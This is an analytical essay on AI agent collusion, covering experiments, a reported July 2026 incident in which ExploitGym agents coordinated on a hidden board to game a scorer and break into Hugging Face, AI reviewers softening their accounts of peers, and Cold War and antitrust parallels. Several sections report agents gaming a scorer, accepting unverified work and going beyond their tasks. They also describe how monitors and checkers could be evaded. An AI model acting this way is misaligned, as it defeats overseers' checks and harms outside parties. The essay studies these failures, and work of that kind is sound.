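Other plans failed because both conspirators wanted the same thing. In one variation, the pair tried to steer teammates by claiming authority or by presenting a selfish choice as a favour. In the worst cases, both agents went for the same job, so the pair missed out on more than two and a half times as many points as it did without these tactics. The coordination games also showed that identical agents find it hard to split roles. Pairs did better when they gave misleading advice that sounded helpful. A plain instruction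 to maximise joint reward also worked better than one that encouraged deception and manipulation.

An investigator who reads only the messages will therefore count plots that the agents never carry out. But the results alone may not reveal a failed plot that could succeed with better coordination.

How much harm a pair can do depends heavily on what its members control. In a hospital task, one agent distributed supplies and each of the others ran a department. Coalitions that included the supplier usually achieved their aims, whether they wanted to enrich themselves or damage the whole system. Coalitions of departments often fell short because they had fewer useful actions. This suggests that a company with twenty reviewers and one agent that summarises their reports should watch the summariser most closely.

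Monitoring also reduced the benefit of collusion. Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini read the private channel of pairs they had told to collude, and post any suspicious messages where the whole team could see them. Over 40 problems, the pair's advantage fell from 3.8 points to 0.4. The colluding agents ran on the same model as the monitor, so copies of a model don't always hide each other's collusion, at least when one is clearly told to report it and has no incentive to stay silent. But the researchers told the monitor to flag any agents that privately agreed who would take which job, regardless of the effect on others. In an ordinary team, that instruction would also flag a lot of useful planning.

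### Approving work that nobody has checked

Rates were much higher in a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed in 2026, in which two agents can approve each other's work without the complete log that the rule requires. Luo and colleagues report that Shi's team found agents began accepting unverified work in 93.6% of interactions across ten models.

The reward explains most of this. An agent's expected payoff is 10p for accepting and 10(1 − p) for rejecting, where p is the chance that its partner's work is correct, so it does better by accepting whenever p is above one half.

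The agents don't seem to work this out in advance, because they never both accept in the first episode. An agent follows the rule and rejects its partner's work, then gets feedback that its verdict was wrong because the work was fine. After a few such episodes, the agent often writes a private note that loosens the rule. In the records from the original study, 98 of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6 wrote such a note before they first accepted unverified work. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting 64% of the time after a loosening note and 11% of the time after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 0%.

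A company might try to fix this by penalising reviewers that approve faulty work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection costs 1, and approving faulty work costs 1 + λ. Accepting then earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average, and rejecting earns (1 − p) − p. Luo and colleagues show that accepting without evidence still pays more if

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

Agents have less reason to check each other as they become more reliable. At the study's 87% success rate, the extra penalty must exceed 11 points to make blind acceptance unprofitable. If partners are right 99% of the time, it must exceed 196 points.

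These incentives suggest parallel behaviour, and Luo and colleagues also have more direct evidence for it. They trained a model to reject work unless the log had arrived, and paired it with an untrained agent. The trained agent kept rejecting work, but the untrained agent's behaviour didn't change. If the untrained agent had been accepting work only in return for acceptance, it would have stopped accepting.

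The training method rewards agents for having evidence behind their verdicts. An agent that hasn't received the log earns nothing for rejecting its partner's work and loses a point for accepting it, even if the work turns out to be correct. After fewer than 200 training interactions, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work fell from 65% to 1%, and the agents still did their own tasks about as well. A company could use this method only where it can automatically check that the evidence arrived.

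### When the reward stops

If the reward fully explained the agents' behavior, they should return to the rule once the reward ends. Cahyono tested this by saving each pair's history once both agents had accepted unverified work in two episodes, then continuing that same history under different conditions. The test used 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

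| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with a notice to the agents | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unverified acceptance costs 10 points, no explanation | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops and past chat disappears | 0 | 100 | 45 |
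| Reward stops and all memory disappears | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward at any point | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents needed the reward to start breaking the rule, but not to continue. Most pairs continued even under the penalty, when accepting unverified work could earn at most zero on average and rejecting it at least zero, however good the partner was. But they had only four episodes to learn from the penalty, and without a message they saw only a lower reward.

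These agents broke rules together more than their current incentives would have led someone to expect. This is an important exception to the complaint that people assume too much collusion. If an operator removes a bad incentive, the behaviour may continue.

The samples are small, and all of the main results come from one game. For GPT-6-Luna, the notice lowered the rate in only 8 of the 15 histories, so it's unclear whether the notice had any effect. Even a result of 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 80%. Cahyono used only pairs that had started accepting each other's work within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start may stop doing so more easily, so the percentages could be too high for agents in general.

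Habit is an obvious explanation, since language models often continue patterns in their own records. To test this, Cahyono cut some histories off before the first joint acceptance, when they contained mostly rejections, and changed the rule to allow approval based on a summary. Almost every agent accepted immediately (29 or 30 out of 30 for each model), so a record of rejecting didn't make them keep rejecting.

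This is only a partial answer, because the new rule gave the agents an explicit reason to change, while in the main experiment the rule stayed the same and they could carry on as before. The message naming the violation did give them a reason, and GPT-6-Luna's rate fell to 19%, so habit might explain much of that model's behaviour. It explains less for the other two models, which mostly kept accepting even after this message.

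Cahyono thinks the agents had learned that a summary is good enough evidence. A further test supports this, because agents that had been willing to skip a check they couldn't carry out rarely covered for a partner whose work they could see was bad. Once the agents could send complete logs, Cahyono planted faulty work and counted how often the partner approved it. Agents with a history of joint acceptance approved it in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models, about as often as new agents.

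The test with a replaced partner gives a rough upper limit on how much of the behaviour was collusion in the strict sense. With no reward and a new partner that always rejected, acceptance fell from 88% to 73% for GPT-6-Luna, from 100% to 99% for DeepSeek and from 100% to 56% for Gemini. Depending on the model, between almost none and nearly half of the behaviour may have relied on the old partner. These shares may be too high, because some agents may have stopped accepting after reading the new partner's messages about the rule.

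The reward was still in place, and the newcomers soon learned to accept too. In pairs of different models, joint acceptance returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. A company that replaces one reviewer with a model from another developer may therefore see the same problem return within a few releases, unless it also changes the reward.

### Accepting an openly unfair advantage

It is clearer that the agents rely on each other in the games that Zeng and Rudzicz used. In one, Liar's Bar, four players put down cards and make claims about them that may be false. Only the next player may challenge a claim, and losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination. Two players with a private channel can show each other their cards and agree not to challenge each other.

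Players shared their cards in about 80% of 1,869 private messages and promised not to challenge each other in about 74%. Members of the alliance challenged 31% of the time, compared with 98% in games without the private channel. They bluffed only slightly more often, but their average score per game tripled. This is collusion in the strict sense if each player spares its partner because it expects the same in return, and the promises suggest that it does. However, the players were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their only task was to win a game.

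Larger models took part only in the first stage, where an agent decides whether to accept a secret tool. Six of the eight almost always accepted tools that the offer described as unfair, but acceptance depended heavily on the wording and the instructions. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted a secret strategic hint 14% of the time instead of 100%, though it still always accepted a private channel. When the offer no longer came from the game's designer, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel about half the time, so it may have treated the designer's offer as permission. When the offer raised ethical concerns, none of the larger models accepted more than 16% of the time.

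The other two larger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer that mentioned unfairness. With neutral wording, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Zeng and Rudzicz found that wording had the same effect on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Accepting a private channel isn't necessarily collusive when the offer doesn't mention unfairness, since people at work use private channels all the time. But a company that tests whether its agents refuse to collude should also try offers that don't mention unfairness.

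A refusal also protects people only if it prevents an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a hint, but in 97% of cases it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner. Claude refused, so only 3% of these alliances formed. GPT-4.1 would have formed more alliances with almost any other partner.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what happened next. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

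Roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents with such tasks began looking for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. At first they did this independently, because each had its own impossible task and its own reason to cheat. They then used the board to work on it together.

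Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the scorer required. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they looked for a way to fool this check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. But as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could apparently have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Their mistaken belief about the check can therefore explain the attack, but their actual payoffs can't.

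### Did the agents have the same goal?

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own task to pass, but a trick that fooled the scorer would work for all of them, and one agent could use it without taking anything from the others. METR describes this as a common objective. The situation is very different from one in which two AIs want to fill the universe with different things, because these agents had little reason to betray each other and no gains to divide.

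The incident shows that many instances of one model, given the same kind of task and a way to communicate, can join in serious wrongdoing against an outsider. It is much weaker evidence that AIs with conflicting goals would do so. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents show that different models can cooperate, but both models came from the same developer and faced the same test.

A purely selfish agent might also have waited for others to find the trick. METR found that the agents helped partly because they expected the board's research to be broadly useful and partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". In their reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned task.

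Training may have contributed, as one of the researchers METR spoke to noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some settings. The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that began with that agent. To that extent, the group looks more like a smaller number of organisers with many willing helpers than hundreds of agents each deciding to collude. The coordination was also imperfect, and some efforts ended in conflicts over shared resources.

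### Giving up a score for the group

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but could help others find a way to cheat. For example, an agent might deliberately disable the program it was supposed to break into, and it would almost certainly fail its task if the idea didn't work. METR found several cases in which agents crashed or ended their own runs this way while sending useful information to the board.

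The agents often gave up little by helping, though this looks like real sacrifice. Recruiters on the board looked for agents that had little of their working budget left. They also approached agents that expected the scorer to disqualify them whatever they did, and so had nothing to lose by helping. One recruiter pointed out that its target faced "NO scoring value loss".

Even agents that still had some chance of passing needed to care only slightly about the others to volunteer. In an invented example, an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chance of each of 100 other agents by one percentage point. By volunteering, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and adds 1 across the other agents. It would volunteer even if it gave their scores only a fiftieth of the weight of its own. A few volunteers therefore aren't enough to conclude that the agents put the group first.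 Agents that gave up a good chance of passing would be much stronger evidence.

### Agents that stayed out

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. METR adds that some may have helped only briefly.

That leaves at most about 50 agents in this group that didn't join quickly. The percentage alone doesn't show which of them objected and which were busy with something else, joined later or reached the end of their run. Some of the 500 or so board users that never took part in the attack had finished before it started, so not all of them refused.

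The 90% describes agents that had already spent hours on an unsanctioned board where most of the activity was about cheating, so it doesn't estimate how likely AI agents in general are to join an attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the board. Most of the others may never have found it, so the 6% doesn't measure agents' willingness to collude either. To estimate that willingness, somebody would have to show the board to randomly chosen agents, including ones with tasks they could complete honestly.

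The incident counts against relying on the number of agents alone. If each of the 533 agents had independently had a 1% chance of warning a person, the chance of at least one warning would have been 99.5%. But the attack continued until Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, so if any agent did warn a person, the warning didn't stop the others in time. The incident is consistent with Drexler's argument, which requires different systems, limited communication and somebody who acts on a single objection. Here, nearly all the agents ran on one model and shared a message board.

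### A model that investigates its own kind

METR had only six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second reviewer to recheck the case, and that reviewer answered that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the board.

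That is close to what the company with two software reviewers fears. The second reviewer did harm because it made the first report seem too harsh. Yet neither reviewer had an obvious reason to protect the culprit, and METR didn't catch either of them lying. Language models may take on the perspective of whatever they read, or they may be more lenient towards text that resembles their own, as Goel and colleagues found with models used as judges. METR could distinguish between these explanations by giving the reviewers a similar transcript from a human intruder or an unrelated model.

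METR also warns that these reviewers may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. A reviewer that accepts the agents' own account can make their conduct look more innocent and their organisation more effective than they were. This could distort the explanation of why the agents joined, but it has little effect on the counts of messages and participants.

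## Why people see opponents as one bloc

METR warned that the AI reviewers it used to read the Hugging Face transcripts may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. People make the same mistake about each other. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that governments tend to see other governments as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are.

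He explained this mainly by the limits of what an outsider can see. A government sees what another government does, but not the bargaining, misunderstandings and ignored instructions that came first. It then looks for a plan that would explain everything it saw. It knows that no such plan would explain its own policies, but it doesn't make the same allowance for others. In the late 1880s, for example, American and German agents in Samoa behaved provocatively towards each other. Washington and Berlin each tended to assume that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's were carrying out official policy.

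Jervis also cites reports that unions and employers each tend to think the other side takes orders from above, and that Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each see the other party as more united, though at most one party can be right. He offered these ideas as hypotheses supported by examples, and didn't measure how large the error is or how often people make it. He developed them in a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

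### The communist bloc

In the early 1950s, many American officials treated the Soviet Union and China as a single opponent run from Moscow. Starting in 1952, some of the government's own analysts pointed to signs that the two were splitting, but policymakers took years to accept it. In 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought each other along their border.

People could explain almost anything by treating their opponents as a single bloc. A reviewer who had fought in Malaya as a young marine gives an example in the London Review of Books, in his review of *Constructing the Monolith*, Marc Selverstone's history of British and American policy. Hungary's communist government once offered to exchange a British businessman for Lee Meng, a guerrilla whom a court in Malaya had condemned to death. The British press immediately declared that the "Communist monolith" was at work, with the Kremlin sending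 orders to Beijing, Budapest and the Malayan jungle. The reviewer later concluded that the guerrillas he had fought mostly wanted independence and civic rights, and that they looked to China for inspiration more than to the Soviet Union.

American officials were less united in the belief that communists formed one bloc than their speeches suggested. After Yugoslavia broke with Stalin in 1948, some hoped China would follow. In 1949, two diplomats wrote that a communist monolith didn't yet exist, and that treating all communists alike discouraged them from splitting. They and their colleagues mostly kept such ideas private because they feared the public's reaction. When North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950, most officials took the invasion as proof of central control.

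Even so, the National Security Council's 1953 statement *U.S. Policy Towards Communist China* is quite careful about the Sino-Soviet alliance. It describes the alliance as strong for the time being, because both partners had much sharper conflicts with the West than with each other, but predicts that any danger to it would come mainly from "the inner workings of the partnership".

*Calling the Sino-Soviet Split*, Ford's history of the CIA's work on the question, gives the fullest account of what the analysts knew. In April 1952, CIA officers who read Soviet and Chinese propaganda reported that the two countries differed over Soviet aid in Korea and over China's status among communist states. A year later, others noticed that Moscow was responding coolly to claims that Mao had made a new contribution to Marxist theory. In 1956 the agency set up a special group to study the relationship.

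The official estimates, which several agencies had to agree on, changed much more slowly.

| Date | Official estimate |
|---|---|
| 1952 | Moscow doesn't completely control Beijing |
| 1956 | Ties won't weaken significantly through at least the end of 1960 |
| 1957 | Either side is highly unlikely to let conflicts damage the alliance |
| 1959 | Neither side has a feasible alternative to the alliance |
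| August 1960 | Discord has risen sharply, but the forces holding the two together will remain stronger for five years |
| December 1960 | The two are unlikely to resolve their basic differences |
| 1962 | The chance of avoiding a split that year is no better than even |

The change in late 1960 followed much better evidence. Moscow had suddenly withdrawn its experts from China, and Western intelligence services had obtained angry letters between the Soviet and Chinese Communist parties. Vice President Nixon had asked in 1959 whether the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, might be faking a quarrel. Even after the new evidence, many senior officials didn't believe the two countries had split. In 1963 CIA director John McCone told the National Security Council that the differences were very great but not very deep. A few CIA officers believed for years that the two governments had staged the whole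 dispute to deceive the West. Someone who believes this can treat even an open quarrel as evidence of coordination.

Ford was one of the analysts who saw the split coming, so he may be kind to his own side. But he concedes that until about 1960 they had little hard evidence and relied on clues that many readers considered flimsy. He thinks their main advantage was knowing the history of China and Russia, including that Russia had taken huge territories from China and that Stalin had given far more military help to Mao's enemies than to Mao. The doubters tended to be experts on communist theory. In one meeting, they explained that the theory distinguished between two kinds of contradiction, and that the Sino-Soviet dispute was the harmless kind. Yaphe, in *Sino-Soviet Split, 1949*, finds that several experts had argued convincingly in the late 1940s that a split was coming, also without special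 intelligence.

But some experts underestimated the Sino-Soviet split. According to ChinaTalk's *Heretics in the CIA*, Allen Whiting judged in 1955 that criticism of Moscow came from people too far from China's leaders to threaten the alliance, though he later accepted that the split was real. In 1962, George Kennan, one of the diplomats who had hoped in 1948 that China might leave the bloc, expected the quarrel to ease.

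People who believed in the bloc were partly right. China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance in 1950, Soviet pilots flew in the Korean War, and Moscow approved the North Korean invasion. An American general who planned in 1952 for the two allies to fight separately would have made a dangerous mistake. Officials went wrong later, when they kept the same view as the facts changed. Jervis's explanation fits the outward signs of solidarity that misled them, but domestic politics also made it politically risky for them to say that communists disagreed.

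### Seeing others as alike and as a unit

Psychologists have studied two habits that could lead people to see their opponents as one bloc. One is to judge members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. In a 1980 experiment, George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of a man making a choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people. They told the students which of the two universities he attended and asked how many others there would choose the same. Students generalised more from his choice if he came from the other university, at least when they had no strong expectation beforehand.

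Boldry, Gaertner and Quinn (2007) combined 177 results, from 173 samples and 12,078 participants, on how varied people judge their own group and other groups to be. They found a "small but reliable" tendency to see more variety in one's own group. Psychologists usually call an effect small if it is about 0.2 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen judgement of someone's own group would show more variety than a randomly chosen judgement of another group about 56% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if there were no difference. The tendency can also reverse. Simon and Brown (1987) found that members of a minority may see their own group as the more uniform one.

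An effect this small can't explain why someone is certain their opponents are united. People can also see others as alike without expecting them to act together. A voter may think all members of another party are greedy and therefore expect them to betray each other.

The other habit is closer to a belief in collusion. People tend to assume that others who act alike share a purpose, although each may have its own reason to act that way. In 2006, Ip, Chiu and Wan published five experiments on "entitativity", psychologists' term for how far people see a group as a single unit. They varied whether the members of a group had the same skin colour and whether they moved in the same way. People who saw the members move alike consistently inferred that they had a common goal. Matching skin colour led people to infer common traits instead, and only in some conditions. The experiments are better evidence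 that the tendency to assume a shared purpose exists than of how strong it is when people know more about a group.

In a 2015 experiment, Marlena Fraune and her colleagues showed each participant a video of either one robot or several. The robots resembled people, animals or machines. Groups made people more positive about some types of robot and more negative about others, so larger numbers alone weren't enough to frighten people.

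*Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes* (Fraune et al., 2017) compared people's reactions to a single robot, a group of robots that looked and acted alike, and a group whose members differed. People found the uniform group more threatening and were more willing to see the robots in the varied group as having minds. But people can feel threatened by a group without expecting its members to coordinate. They may also have good reason to worry more about identical machines, since a fault in one is probably a fault in all.

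### Do people who fear AI treat it as an alien "other"?

Hanson applies a similar idea to AI in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He argues that frightened people often coordinate against whatever frightens them by calling it dangerously different. He calls this "othering" and describes it as an attempt to present a united front, so on his account the people doing it are also trying to form a bloc.

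Robin Hanson wrote *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, after recording conversations with people who held many different views about AI risk. He thinks the best single explanation for their disagreement is how strongly each person sides with humans against AIs. Those who side more strongly with humans tend to see AIs as "less varied", more selfish and deceptive, and better able to coordinate a violent revolution. Hanson argues that this partiality explains why these views go together, which would otherwise be puzzling.

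The correlation is fairly easy to explain, though. Someone who believes that AIs will be selfish and deceptive has a reason to worry more about whether they could coordinate, and to want people to take humanity's side. Jervis made the same point about the Cold War, in reply to some psychologists who thought it was irrational for Westerners to distrust anyone the Soviets praised. He said this was logical for a person who believed the Soviets were aggressive. Hanson accepts that causation may run in both directions, and his evidence comes from conversations rather than a survey that measured each belief separately.

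Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, replies that some differences are good reasons for fear. If Bob likes to murder people and is about to gain a lot of power, his neighbours aren't prejudiced for wanting to stop him. Carlsmith adds that people such as Yudkowsky don't object to AIs for being made of silicon, and are generally willing to care about AIs that can be happy or suffer.

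Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument in three steps. First, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people and to have worthless values. Second, neither expectation is correct. Third, the extra fear is therefore mere partiality. Carlsmith thinks the whole argument depends on the second step, and finds Hanson's case for it too quick. Companies may train AIs to fit into human jobs without giving them human values, and laws may stop protecting people once AIs hold most of the power. But he takes seriously Hanson's point that human values will also change greatly without AI, and thinks people who want to control what future minds value should feel some discomfort about wanting that.

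This reply defends the fear of AIs but not the belief that they would act together, as Barnett pointed out in a comment on the essay. He thinks Hanson also objects to the assumption that AIs form a natural coalition, and he links this assumption to the habit of seeing other groups as uniform. He compares AIs to clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else but don't think of themselves as a side. He also mentions a well-known takeover story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which uses the name "Alex" both for one copy of a model and for all the copies together.

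Barnett's analogy works best for AIs that differ as much as clever people do. Copies of one model with similar tasks have more in common, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. Another commenter replied that even without a natural coalition, the result could look much the same to people if most of the AIs weren't on the human side. A writer who uses one name for many copies might have a reason to think they share a goal, so a critic has to examine that reason before blaming bias.

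### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit but for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026 and gave the public a large group of agents to react to. People were "welcome to observe", according to its slogan. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that the agents posted about their work, their owners and the experience of being watched, and that some observers called the site a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents.

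Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, looked like a society because of the totals on its homepage. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the homepage, which lists over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. At those totals, nearly half of the agents can't have written a post. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* concludes that the agents were either thinly imitating human social media, without sustained exchanges, or socialising in a way very unlike people.

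Visitors also saw an unusual sample of posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites earlier research finding that the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of all upvotes. It also cites a finding that 18.4% of posts contained language urging some action. That figure doesn't measure whether any agent complied, though it sounds alarming.

Agents may not have written the most striking posts on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in its interactions. But *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz, on an exposed database with millions of access keys, that calls Moltbook a network that "any human can control". *Let There Be Claws* (2026) raises the question of whether the site's structure came from the agents' own interactions or from central promotion and outside coordination.

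People who saw Moltbook as a society probably read too much into it, although nobody seems to have surveyed how many of them thought the agents shared a purpose. The shallow conversations there don't show that agents can't coordinate, because most of the agents had no common task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did have one, and they used their message board to work on it.

### How courts test for agreement

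American antitrust courts regularly decide whether companies that behave alike have agreed to do so. Two Supreme Court decisions make it harder for a plaintiff to rely on similar behavior as evidence of an agreement.

In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese competitors of conspiring for about twenty years to sell televisions in the United States at a loss, in order to drive the Americans out and then charge monopoly prices. The Supreme Court majority thought this plan made little economic sense, because the Japanese firms would have accepted certain losses for uncertain profits, and each would have been tempted to let the others bear the losses. After two decades, the American companies RCA and Zenith still had the largest market shares. The Japanese firms had coordinated in some ways, including by setting minimum export prices, but minimum prices would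 have made it harder to undercut rivals.

The court held that conduct doesn't support an inference of conspiracy if the accused companies had no rational motive to conspire and an innocent explanation is equally plausible. To reach a trial, the plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently. Four of the nine justices dissented, arguing that the majority was weighing evidence it should have left to a jury.

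In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), regional telephone companies had stayed out of each other's territories and resisted new competitors in their own, and customers claimed that they must have agreed to do so. The court dismissed the claim because each company had an obvious reason to resist newcomers on its own, and former monopolies might have preferred to stay where they were. Under the ruling, a complaint can't proceed if it only describes parallel conduct and asserts an agreement.

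Suppose one in ten groups of sellers colludes. Colluding groups raise prices together 95% of the time, but independent groups do so 90% of the time because their costs rise together. Seeing a joint price rise then increases the probability of collusion only from 10% to 10.5%. Turning away profitable customers would be stronger evidence if half of colluding groups did it but only 5% of independent groups did. Seeing that would raise the probability from 10% to 53%. If the sellers lack a motive to collude, the starting probability is lower than 10%.

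The legal test helps prevent false accusations but misses some real collusion. Calvano's pricing programs punished each other's price cuts without communicating, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove an agreement between them. A court's finding that there is too little evidence of an agreement doesn't establish that the companies acted independently.

### What a bias can and can't tell us

People tend to exaggerate their opponents' unity, which is a reason to check a belief that AIs would collude but doesn't show that the belief is wrong. Officials who believed in a communist bloc were right about the Korean invasion, whatever habits of thought had led them to that view. Similarly, Jervis argues that Winston Churchill was right about Hitler but no more open-minded than Neville Chamberlain, since both men fitted each new fact about Germany to their existing views.

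Jervis also doubts that people should always correct for such a bias when they act. Suppose that treating a friendly state as hostile does 1 unit of harm, and treating a hostile state as friendly does 20. It is then better to treat a state as hostile whenever the chance that it is hostile exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Someone who does this may seem to exaggerate the danger even if their estimate is accurate.

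To find out whether AI experts overestimate collusion, researchers would have to ask them how likely it is and compare their answers with what AIs then do. No published study appears to have done this. The psychological experiments measured beliefs about groups of people or feelings about robots, and Hanson interpreted conversations. A researcher could do part of this with little extra work by describing an experiment such as Cahyono's to experts before running it, and asking them how many pairs would accept unverified work and how many would stop once the reward ended. Comparing their predictions with the results would show whether they overestimate or underestimate collusion among current agents.

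## What safety cases assume about collusion

A company that wants to rely on AI reviewers has to address possible collusion in its safety case before researchers know whether experts overestimate it. Some AI safety documents leave collusion out, some assume it won't happen, some assume it will, and others use evidence to argue how likely it is.

### Three checkers

Suppose three AI checkers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they always miss the same faults, all three miss 10%.

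Now suppose a fifth of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as a gap in the training data that all three share. All three then miss the same 2% of faults. Each checker misses another 8% for unrelated reasons, but all three miss the same fault this way only about 0.05% of the time. The total is about 2%, twenty times the figure for independent checkers.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checkers all miss | Three checkers all miss | Ten checkers all miss |
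|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding a third independent checker cuts the miss rate to a tenth of the rate with two. If a fifth of the misses share a cause, the third checker hardly helps, and seven more add almost nothing.

If the checkers' honest errors are independent but they agree to hide 2% of faults, the company never learns of roughly 2.1% of faults. A safety case that multiplies the checkers' error rates underestimates missed faults by about the same amount whether the checkers collude or their honest errors overlap, and language models' errors do overlap.

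Whether checkers miss the same faults because of shared blind spots or collusion affects whether the developer can detect the problem. To measure shared blind spots, the developer can plant faults and count how many get past all the checkers. If it plants 3,000 and at least one checker catches each of them, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such faults would get past every checker. But colluding checkers that recognise the test could report every planted fault and still hide the real ones.

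### Tests of one agent at a time

Many safety documents leave out collusion because the tests behind them involve only one agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) reported that evaluations of dangerous capabilities and dispositions were "currently performed in isolation". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of safety benchmarks, lists collusion among the dynamics that "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations".

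The same gap exists in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) found only two exceptions. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes some basic tests of what several agents can do together, and some cards report results from Vending Bench Arena, where agents compete to make money. Developers could still discuss collusion in a card without testing for it, but they would have little evidence.

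Testing several agents together can reveal collusion that a single-agent test would miss. In the Vending Bench Arena simulation, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels after Anthropic had trained it to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic attributed this behaviour partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. It left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

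Models that are safe separately can also be dangerous together without colluding. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and co-authors, who tried to get models to write vulnerable code. Single models succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave Claude 3 Opus the difficult parts and gave a less restricted Llama 2 model the parts Claude would refuse, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Neither model had to expect anything of the other, because the researchers did all the coordinating. A separate safety case for each model would not have covered this risk, nor would one limited to collusion.

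Some documents mention collusion but take no position on how likely it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "undesirable collusion between agents" among the risks that designers should avoid, along with miscoordination and conflict. It adds that developers don't currently train language-model agents to deal strategically with competitors or adversaries. Researchers at Google DeepMind also listed collusion as a way for groups of agents to fail, and called for benchmarks and test environments.

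Such tests are hard for one developer to run. Agents from rival companies will interact in the real world, so the companies would have to test them together, and Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of failures between agents that "no single organisation's controls can reach". One company's safety case covers at most its own side of such an interaction.

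### When the argument depends on isolation

A safety case can also discuss collusion and still depend on it not happening. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that does research for the company that built it. In training, the AI debates itself before a simulated human judge, under rules that should make honesty the best strategy for both sides.

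Once trained, the AI works in a data centre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It then hands over a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues argue that training keeps the rate of bad actions low and that sabotaging the research would take several bad actions. They concede that this argument "only works if each iteration is isolated and cannot coordinate with other iterations".

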